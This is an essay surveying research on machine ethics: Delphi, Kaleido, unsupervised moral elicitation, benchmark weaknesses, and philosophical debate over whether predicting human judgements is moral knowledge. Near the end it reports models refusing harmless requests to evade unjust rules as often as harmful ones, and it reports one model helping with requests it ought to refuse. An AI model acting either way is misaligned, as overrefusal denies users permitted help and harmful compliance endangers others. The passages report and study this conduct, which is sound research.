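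Kaleido learned from 31,000 situations selected from queries that people had submitted to the Delphi website. GPT-4 wrote 218,000 values, rights and duties for these situations, about seven for each, with explanations. To learn what is irrelevant, Kaleido also trained on situations paired with values that GPT-4 had written for other situations. Kaleido therefore learned to predict what GPT-4 would list, which may differ from what people would consider.

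All three crowd workers approved 91% of the entries they checked in GPT-4's lists of values. When asked to add anything missing, they did so only 0.35% of the time. This is weak evidence that the lists are complete, since leaving a box empty is quicker than thinking of a value that GPT-4 missed.

People also compared the finished system's lists with GPT-4's for 200 new situations. They preferred the coverage of the standard version, with eight entries per list, 65% of the time. They preferred a longer version with 11 entries 86% of the time, and a shorter one with five entries 27% of the time. GPT-4's lists averaged seven entries. The coverage scores therefore seem to depend heavily on list length.

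In a better check, 18 people judged whether each of 700 values, rights and duties was relevant. Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who said yes, and the largest version did worst. A model can evidently produce lists that people approve of without accurately predicting which items they consider relevant.

Kaleido can also give a verdict by multiplying each value's relevance by its support or opposition and adding up the results. In an invented example, honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and fully opposes the lie, while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.7 and fully supports it. The total is −0.9 + 0.7 = −0.2, so the verdict is mildly against lying. A user who doesn't care about honesty could set its weight to zero and get a verdict in favour of lying.

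The table compares these verdicts with the labels in the four parts of the Norm Bank. Kaleido was not trained on those labels, except for a simple adjustment to its final scores in the third row.

| Correct (%) | Social Bias Frames | ETHICS | Moral Stories | Social Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | 63.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Kaleido | 64.4 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 48.2 |
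| Kaleido, adjusted | 69.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 63.0 |
| Delphi | 82.9 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 78.0 |

Kaleido did fairly well where the answer was simply right or wrong. On Social Chemistry, where it also had to recognise neutral acts, it barely beat always guessing the most common label. Delphi's 92.8% is the share of its written answers that crowd workers found plausible. When the class it chose had to match the label (last row), Delphi scored lower than that on all four parts, and lowest on Social Chemistry, where it had to tell good acts from neutral ones.

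### Judgements without human labels

If a few thousand labels are almost enough, a model may not need any. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, using a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The method starts from a *base model*, which has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant.

The method gives a few claims random labels, true or false, and then adds and revises labels one at a time. It scores a set of labels higher when the model can easily predict each label from all the others, and lower when labels contradict each other. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

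The test data includes the claim "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." Suppose the method has labelled this claim true, along with an invented one, "It's rude to quit a job with no notice." The labels contradict each other, so one must change. If the set also contains "It's considerate to warn your boss before you leave", labelled true, the model will probably predict the labels more easily when the "polite" claim is labelled false, even though no person has told it which answer is right.

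Alizadeh and colleagues applied the method to four open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Norm Bank, each model's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time. The chat versions of the same models did worse, even with many labelled examples in the prompt. Training the models on their own labels worked about as well as training on human labels, and slightly better for three of the four. But the human labels in this comparison came from the same small sample, so the result doesn't show that a model's own labels can replace the full set of 1.7 million.

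On ETHICS, the method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on everyday moral judgements from 67% to 96%. On the part based on utilitarianism, where the model must choose the more pleasant of two events, its accuracy rose only from 49% to 60%. Human labels still had an advantage on ETHICS as a whole, but further training on the models' own labels removed it on most tasks.

The method also reduced bias on the human-rights statements that Jiang and colleagues wrote. Base models erred on 12.0% of them on average, chat versions on 9.9%, and the new method on 4.1%. Delphi's error rate was lower still, perhaps because its training data included examples written to counter stereotypes.

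Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have considerable moral reasoning ability that only needs drawing out. The scores do suggest that ordinary text contains most of the judgements in these datasets, which would not be surprising, since much of Social Chemistry began as Reddit posts. But the four models date from 2024 or later, when both datasets had been public for years, so the pretraining text may have included some of the test items with their labels. A model that had memorised them would rate the correct labels as especially coherent. Repeating the experiment with newly written situations would help to separate the two explanations.

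### Predicting how a community reacts

A system that has learned a group's usual opinions may still fail to predict how the group will react to a particular event. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested this with 9,947 comments from 207 Reddit communities on 2,166 news articles, posted during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one comment on each post under each of three conditions. They were given no information about the community, its name only, or its name and self-description with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5 then classified the attitude and tone of the real and simulated comments. The comments are reactions to news rather than moral verdicts, but predicting either requires knowing what a group finds objectionable.

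Information about the community helped the models match its general profile, such as how negative its comments were on average. It helped much less with individual articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the attitude right 59% of the time without the community's name and 63% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 63% to 62%. Both models tended to be negative about news that the communities had received neutrally or well.

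The models were closer to the achievable score than their results may suggest. Community members disagreed with each other, so even a copy of the most popular real comment would have matched the community's attitude only 68% of the time. Tone was harder to match. Even when Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the community's name and similar tones were grouped together, its tone matched one of the real comments only 42% of the time, compared with 40% for a tone picked at random.

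The effects were also uneven. When given a community's name, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the tone better in 95 communities and worse in 75. When it was also given the description and used step-by-step reasoning, the match was better in 88 communities and worse in 88 than with no information. Wen and colleagues don't try to explain which communities get worse results, so a developer couldn't yet tell in advance which ones such a prompt would misrepresent.

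### When people are divided

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with the whole spread of human opinion. They collected posts from "Am I the Asshole?" dated July to December 2024, after the training cutoff of the GPT models they used. A model rewrote each post to remove the forum's style, and they kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 each. Of the tests described here, this one did the most to prevent models from relying on memory.

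Russo and colleagues asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best single models, which came from OpenAI, and 22 for a panel of several models. The gap was small where people largely agreed. Where people split almost evenly, it was about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the panel, because the models often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable". Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

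Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. A model that always gives the majority's verdict is off by 5 percentage points when 95% of people agree, and by nearly 50 when they split almost evenly. Both answers would count as correct on a test that scores only the majority verdict. Users facing a close call, who have the most reason to ask for advice, would then get one side's view presented as settled.

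The models' explanations also differed from people's. Russo and colleagues used Kaleido to identify the values in both and sorted them into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the mentions in the models' explanations but 35.2% in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Kaleido was trained on text written by GPT-4, so it may detect values more consistently in a model's tidy prose than in Reddit comments, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

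The gap is partly due to how the models were prompted. When the team gave the models sets of values sampled from people's explanations on similar topics, agreement with people improved by 64%. This method needs human explanations to sample from. Where none exist, a system could at least warn that opinions are likely to differ. The Kaleido study measured how strongly the listed values conflicted. This measure distinguished ambiguous from clear dilemmas with 81% accuracy on one dataset, and controversial from uncontroversial acts with 70% accuracy on Social Chemistry.

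### What a high score can hide

Easy cases can hide poor performance on hard ones. Suppose 90% of a test consists of acts like kicking a dog, which a system judges correctly 99% of the time, and that it guesses on the remaining 10%, getting half of them right. Its total score is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 94%. The ETHICS dataset leaves out scenarios on which annotators disagreed, which raises scores in the same way.

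Test items can also share an origin with the training items. Delphi's test came from its own Norm Bank, so a system could score well by learning the habits of the 137 people who wrote most of the rules. Kaleido's situations came from Delphi's website, and its verdicts were compared with the Norm Bank. Alizadeh and colleagues used the Norm Bank and ETHICS. Even the new dilemmas in Russo and colleagues' study came from the forum that supplied scenarios for Social Chemistry and ETHICS. Together, these tests therefore provide less varied evidence than they seem to.

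*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) found similar weaknesses across 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Of these papers, 96% use fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. Three-quarters score answers against a supposedly correct judgement, although reasonable people often disagree.

Snoswell and colleagues are most concerned that nearly every test gives the model a scenario in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. The sentence "A man laughs at his grandmother's funeral" already identifies the laugh as relevant, but an assistant that listened to the whole service would have to notice both the laugh and the joke that came before it. Only three of the 69 papers test whether a model can tell that it needs more information,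 such as whether anyone had told a joke.

None of the experiments on Delphi, Kaleido or the later systems set out to recruit people outside English-speaking countries. The Norm Bank and ETHICS relied mainly on crowd workers in those countries. Sorensen and colleagues had 613 people of varied backgrounds review GPT-4's lists and found no significant differences between groups, but all 613 lived in the United States. Russo and colleagues used an English-language forum that doesn't show where its members live. Wen and colleagues studied communities on four continents, so some of the commenters surely live outside English-speaking countries, but the study kept only comments in English.

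Delphi learned some customs from other countries through English text. It labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. If only Americans judged that answer, they would probably mark it correct.

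## Does predicting people's judgements amount to moral knowledge?

Suppose developers corrected Delphi's answer about eating with the left hand in India, and every other answer that local people would dispute. Delphi would then predict people's judgements very well. That is not the same as *moral knowledge*, which means knowing what is right or wrong, as distinct from knowing what people judge to be right or wrong. Someone who thinks that prediction can nevertheless lead to moral knowledge could argue as follows:

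1. People's moral judgements track what is right to some degree.
2. Datasets record those judgements.
3. A model can learn the pattern in the data.
4. So a model can acquire moral knowledge from the data.

The argument assumes that there are moral truths for people's judgements to reflect. *Metaethics*, the study of how to define morality and whether moral truths exist, has not settled this. But if there are none, neither people nor models have moral knowledge.

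### Do people's judgements track what is right?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. Philosophers often summarise his point as the rule that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. If a survey finds that 90% of people in a town condemn laughing at funerals, it doesn't follow that laughing at funerals is wrong, and surveying more towns wouldn't change that.

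The argument doesn't break Hume's rule, because its opening premise already connects people's judgements with what is right. Given that premise, the 90% figure is evidence, just as a reading is evidence to someone with reason to trust the thermometer. But people can check a thermometer in boiling water, and they have no comparable way to check a moral judgement. They can only compare it with other judgements, or with principles they also have to judge, so the premise has to be justified by something other than a dataset.

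People's reliability also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 101 people has a 60% chance of judging an act correctly, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each person's chance is 40%. This illustrates the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, which says that adding people makes the majority more reliable if individuals do better than chance and less reliable if they do worse. But people who grew up with the same prejudice tend to make the same mistake, so their errors are not independent.

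Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that averaging people's moral judgements is not like measuring something. In a contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess came very close to the true weight. But an ox has a single weight that anyone can check with a scale, and they call it a category error to treat morality the same way. The average moral judgement often reflects the status quo, and they give as examples the justification of slavery in the nineteenth century and the prejudice against Roma people that the majority still holds in some parts of Europe.

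They also quote John Stuart Mill's remark that the universal belief of one age can seem absurd to a later one. Mill was writing about economics, and his example was the belief that money is the same thing as wealth. Such errors show that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems at the time. But past moral errors don't make people's judgements worthless as evidence, just as past errors in economics don't mean that nobody can learn economics from books.

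Slavery is partly a problem of coverage too. More than half of the people in South Carolina in 1860 were enslaved, so a survey of everyone there might well have found a majority against slavery. Better coverage would help less with prejudice against Roma people, because they are a minority and their neighbours' answers would outnumber theirs.

Even though majorities have made all these errors, ethics may still have to start from people's judgements. In 1951 the American philosopher John Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics", in which a philosopher would present many cases to different people and look for principles that explain their judgements. Rawls wanted *considered judgements*, made by informed and impartial people who had thought about the case and had nothing to gain from the answer. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a large-scale version of this procedure, but crowd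 workers paid to label hundreds of sentences may have thought only briefly about many of them.

Rawls later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends". People adjust their principles to fit the judgements they are surest of, and give up judgements that conflict with principles they find more convincing, until the two agree, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. Someone in 1800 might have accepted slavery and also felt certain that it is wicked to sell a child away from its mother. Any principle that explains why the sale is wicked also counts against slavery, so one of the two views must change. This person could discover a widespread moral error just by thinking through views they already held.

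Recorded judgements are therefore reasonable starting material, even if many of them are wrong. But fitting a model to them does not make the adjustment. A model trained on that person's views would predict both the acceptance of slavery and the horror at the sale, and the training would not push it to give up either. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi does not work from both particular judgements and general principles.

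### What a model learns from the labels

Datasets record judgements of short texts, but people may judge the situations themselves differently. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made different choices in moral dilemmas when they faced them in virtual reality instead of reading them. The texts can also be ambiguous. If an annotator answers "yes" to "Should I do my homework?", the label doesn't show whether they were judging what the asker wants, what would serve the asker's goals or what the rules require, and only the last of these could be an ethical question.

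Training then fits the model to the labels, usually by minimising a quantity called the loss. In an earlier example with invented numbers, 38% of annotators said it was wrong to laugh at the funeral. If *q* is the probability that the model gives to "wrong", its average loss on this scenario is

−0.38 log *q* − 0.62 log(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when *q* is 0.38, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce the split among the annotators. The best value of *q* would be the same whether the 38% or the 62% were mistaken, because the formula doesn't include whether the laugh was actually wrong. Talat and colleagues conclude that such a model can at best match a poll of the population that supplied the labels, at the time they supplied them.

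Delphi's answers fit this description fairly well. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that, on standard morality questionnaires, Delphi tended to mirror the moral principles of its annotators' demographic groups, despite some inconsistencies. So a model can learn the pattern in the data, as the argument requires, but that pattern reflects the judgements of particular people, including their mistakes.

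### From description to verdict

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive, but Talat and colleagues object that its answers don't describe anyone's opinion. When someone enters "killing a bear to please your child", Delphi outputs "It's bad", without adding that this is what American crowd workers would probably say. It presents an average of opinions as a verdict, although nobody has argued that the average is correct. Jiang and colleagues count the diversity of their annotators' judgements as a strength. That makes sense for a description, since people disagree, but a system that issues verdicts would contradict itself if its verdicts included conflicting judgements.

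Delphi could avoid part of this problem by stating whose judgement it was predicting. Users who want advice might still take the prediction as a verdict, but they could then ask whether those people were right. Talat and colleagues think such questioning is essential to ethics. They argue that societies form their moral views through debate and dissent, and that computing verdicts from existing opinions, which they call "populism without democracy", leaves no room for either.

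They also argue that nobody is answerable for Delphi's verdicts, because the crowd workers don't control how the system recombines their judgements. This is a good reason not to let such a system make important decisions, but it doesn't show that the system lacks moral knowledge, which is a separate question from who is answerable for its errors.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) extends the objection from averages to every way of combining opinions. Developers have to decide whose opinions count, how to measure them and which rule to combine them with, and each choice is partly moral. One of the paper's examples is a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked, burned child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. The picture documents the horrors of war, but it also shows a real person,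 who is still alive, at a terrible moment.

Suppose 100 people score the option of keeping the picture online. Sixty mildly favour it and give it a score of 1, while 40 strongly oppose it and give it −3. A majority vote keeps the picture. The average score is −0.6, so a rule based on averages removes it. The scores don't show which rule is right. A developer who chooses the majority vote has decided that strong objections count no more than mild approval, and users may never learn about this decision.

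One reply is to let human judgement decide most cases but limit it with principles, such as human rights. Rights could protect Roma people from a hostile majority when a vote can't. Jiang and colleagues favour this kind of combination, and they used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as their standard when testing Delphi for bias. But the developer then has to choose the principles. Jiang and colleagues started from examples partly to keep their own moral views out of the system, and adding principles brings some of those views back in. Clausen and colleagues note that moral theories conflict with each other, so a developer can't look up the right set of principles.

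I would not count this as a fatal problem, since Hume's rule implies that an "ought" has to come from somewhere.

 A published list of principles is also easier to challenge than an average.

### Learning from testimony and argument

People get many of their moral beliefs from what others tell them. A child whose parents say it is cruel to pull the cat's tail can know that it is wrong before being able to explain why. If testimony can give a child moral knowledge, it seems arbitrary to deny that a model can have it just because its information is second-hand.

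The comparison is limited because a sensible listener decides whom to believe. Such a listener would discount a slave trader's opinion of the slave trade, but training on pooled labels gives that opinion the same weight as anyone else's. Many philosophers also think testimony can pass on knowledge without understanding. A child may know not to pull the cat's tail without seeing that the same reason applies to the dog's ears.

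Written records also contain much more than majority opinion. English text from the 1840s includes sermons against slavery, petitions to end it and memoirs by people who had escaped it. This reply gives little support to systems trained on labelled judgements, because labels record only the verdict. It is much stronger for language models trained on ordinary text, because they can learn the arguments that changed people's minds.

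Language models learn bad moral arguments as well as good ones, because they need both to predict text. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, thinks that models clearly gain some deep moral understanding from predicting text, and asks why they learn good moral reasoning when so much of the reasoning in that text is bad. Later training is probably part of the answer, because developers reward some kinds of reasoning over others. If so, a model's moral knowledge depends on its developers' judgement as well as on the text it learned from.

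### Learning without an upbringing

G Gordon Worley III, who entered the EthicsNet contest in 2018, rejected a fixed dataset because people and other animals learn how to behave by acting, getting feedback and wanting to behave like those around them. Young children are so keen to learn norms that they may infer a rule from seeing someone do something once, which is a leap from "is" to "ought". A dataset doesn't give a system any reason to care about the examples in it.

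Worley also argued that lessons should suit the learner's stage of development. For example, parents tell a small child never to hit anyone and leave self-defence for later. Worley proposed a personal assistant, instead of a dataset, that would learn from its users' reactions while helping them with ordinary tasks. The assistant would show how developed it was, so that people could correct it as they would a child or an adult.

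Developers now do something partly similar by training assistants on people's ratings of their answers. But the raters mostly judge text, and the assistant doesn't face the consequences of its actions. Worley also assumed that AI systems would learn norms much as people and animals do, while allowing that other approaches might work. How children learn is good evidence of one way to gain moral knowledge, but it doesn't rule out others.

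The stages come from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory is disputed. Clausen and colleagues report the criticism that he ranked abstract reasoning above other ways of thinking about right and wrong, and so went from describing moral development to judging it.

Feedback doesn't protect a learner from a mistaken majority either. A child in a slaveholding family got plenty of feedback, and much of it taught the child to accept slavery. Worley's point about motive is harder to answer, because a system could have all the right beliefs and still lack any tendency to act on them.

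### What disagreement between cultures means

In the invented funeral example, 25% of people in society A and 90% in society B said the laugh was wrong. What a model could learn from this depends on one's view of morality.

A *relativist* holds that acts are right or wrong relative to a society's norms, so the laugh is wrong in B and acceptable in A. On this view, someone who can predict B's norms is very close to knowing what is right in B, and there is almost no gap between "is" and "ought". Coverage then matters because data from A contain no information about what is right in B. A serious objection is that the view makes a reformer who condemns something her own society accepts wrong by definition, at least until she has persuaded enough people. Someone also has to decide whether the relevant society is a country, a village or an online forum.

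A *universalist* holds that the same basic principles apply to everyone. On this view, one society may be mistaken about the laugh, or laughter may hurt mourners in B and comfort them in A, so that the same principle of kindness supports different behaviour in each. Data from both societies would help distinguish these explanations. Wide coverage also provides more independent evidence. If societies with little contact condemn the same act, their agreement is less likely to come from a shared local prejudice, though agreement between translations of the same book would add no evidence.

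A *pluralist* holds that there are several genuine values and that reasonable people can rank them differently. People in B may put respect for the dead first, while people in A may care more about relieving grief, and neither group need be wrong. On this view, coverage is useful because it reveals values and rankings that a model trained on one society would miss. A pluralist can still reject some of what the data contain, such as contempt for Roma people, because it does not reflect a reasonable ranking of values.

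Lazar takes a position close to the pluralist's. He follows Rawls's later work on how people with deep moral disagreements can share a democracy, and asks whether a model's answer is reasonable instead of whether it is the one right answer. A reasonable answer has to be well argued and fall within a socially acceptable range. The socially acceptable range in 1800 included slavery, so this standard has to rely mainly on the quality of the argument to rule out such views.

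In practice, the three views would often recommend the same behaviour, since everyday norms vary much more between situations than between societies.

### Right answers and right reasons

Researchers disagree about models' moral abilities. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that models' moral reasoning is "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human", although they lack emotion and intention. The philosopher Joshua May doesn't think current systems have any moral competence. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Success could mean predicting what people will say, giving the right answer, or giving it for the right reasons, and each needs its own test.

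Researchers can test prediction by comparing a model's answers with the judgements of people whose opinions it has not seen, including how divided those people are. An accurate prediction of people's judgements can still be a morally wrong answer. GPT-4o said that Kenyans would call wife-beating "never justifiable", which is the right view of wife-beating but not what many Kenyans had told the survey.

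Testing whether a model's moral answers are right requires a standard other than popularity, such as a human-rights principle or a case that nobody seriously disputes. The most informative cases are ones where most people are wrong, because an accurate prediction of their judgement then differs from the right answer. Researchers could, for example, train a model only on text written before 1750 and ask it about slavery. If it condemned slavery when most of the text accepted it, the model would be doing more than following the majority. But this test only works for errors that later generations have recognised, so researchers cannot use it for mistakes that people are making now.

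The third kind of success is the subject of *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026). According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author May works, the paper distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing appropriate answers, while competence means basing those answers on the considerations that matter morally. Some studies have found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a newspaper ethics columnist's, but that is evidence only of performance.

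Haas and colleagues want tests to use questions that can't have been in models' training data, which probably includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them. They also want each scenario repeated in different words and formats. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether the format was multiple choice or short open-ended answers.

Haas and colleagues' most useful proposal is to change one detail of a scenario at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but planning a surprise party can excuse it, and whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. In the funeral example, a tester could add or remove the cousin's joke, which matters, or change the colour of the lectern, which doesn't. A simple score would be the share of relevant changes that alter the model's verdict, minus the share of irrelevant changes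 that do. To use invented numbers, a model that changes its verdict for 18 of 20 relevant changes and 3 of 20 irrelevant ones scores 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0, however often that verdict is right. Someone still has to decide which details are relevant, and that may vary between cultures. Haas and colleagues suggest that a global effort may be needed to develop tests for particular cultures.

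Lazar and his colleagues have run several tests of this general kind. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues had models and people analyse 12 written cases. Judges who didn't know which was which rated the models' analyses at least as highly as the people's. When the researchers added irrelevant details to the cases, the models did worse relative to the people. Lazar reports that in a later test of 1,000 cases, newer models picked out much the same relevant facts with or without such details, and that models are now better at picking out these facts than people, including philosophers. He adds that the test may be too easy to distinguish between good models, though a very small model failed badly.

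*MOREBENCH* (2025) examines how models reach their decisions as well as what they decide. According to Lazar, philosophers wrote detailed criteria for scoring moral analyses of each case, and the best models scored about 60% to 70%. There was no human score for comparison, so Lazar and a colleague gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria, and scores rose as high as 89%. He concludes that reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

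These results make it hard to argue that models only repeat verdicts, but they don't show that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. A model could produce a verdict first and then a good justification for it, as people often do. Snoswell and colleagues' objection to scoring against a supposedly correct judgement also applies to the philosophers' criteria.

Lazar thinks that coherence across many cases would be better evidence, because keeping all its answers consistent is harder for a model than arguing for any side of one question. He and two colleagues built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing more of something good or bad than the last. An invented example is curing one blind person, then two, then five. They had models choose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones. A coherent model should pick the cure more often as the number of people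 rises. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a model with only pretraining scored 10%. Coherence is necessary for reflective equilibrium but not sufficient for moral knowledge, since a slaveholder could hold perfectly consistent views.

### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and notes that either can exist without the other. A person can know that a promise matters and break it anyway, and Lazar points out that a degree in moral philosophy is not the most obvious way to become a better person. Some people also reason badly about ethics but reliably do the right thing.

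In one study, Lazar and two colleagues asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, in cases where helping would harm nobody. They also made requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok tended to help with both. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two apart. Lazar blames the way developers train models to comply with rules, not a lack of ability. If he is right, some of these models could have explained why a rule was unjust and still refused to help anyone evade it.

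Talat and colleagues think developers should leave moral decisions to people rather than rely on a machine's moral knowledge or motives. They want AI systems to have built-in safeguards that, like seat belts, protect people without understanding ethics. Lazar replies that AI agents now act in too many kinds of situation for anyone to write rules for all of them or review every decision, so some system has to recognise the reasons that apply. Even an external safeguard that blocks harmful actions must be able to tell which actions are harmful.

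Written dilemmas can't show whether a model would act on what it knows, because the model gives up nothing by answering them. A better test would give an agent an ordinary job, such as clearing a backlog of refund requests, in which cheating some customers would finish the work sooner. The tester would not mention ethics, and would record what the agent did rather than what it said afterwards.
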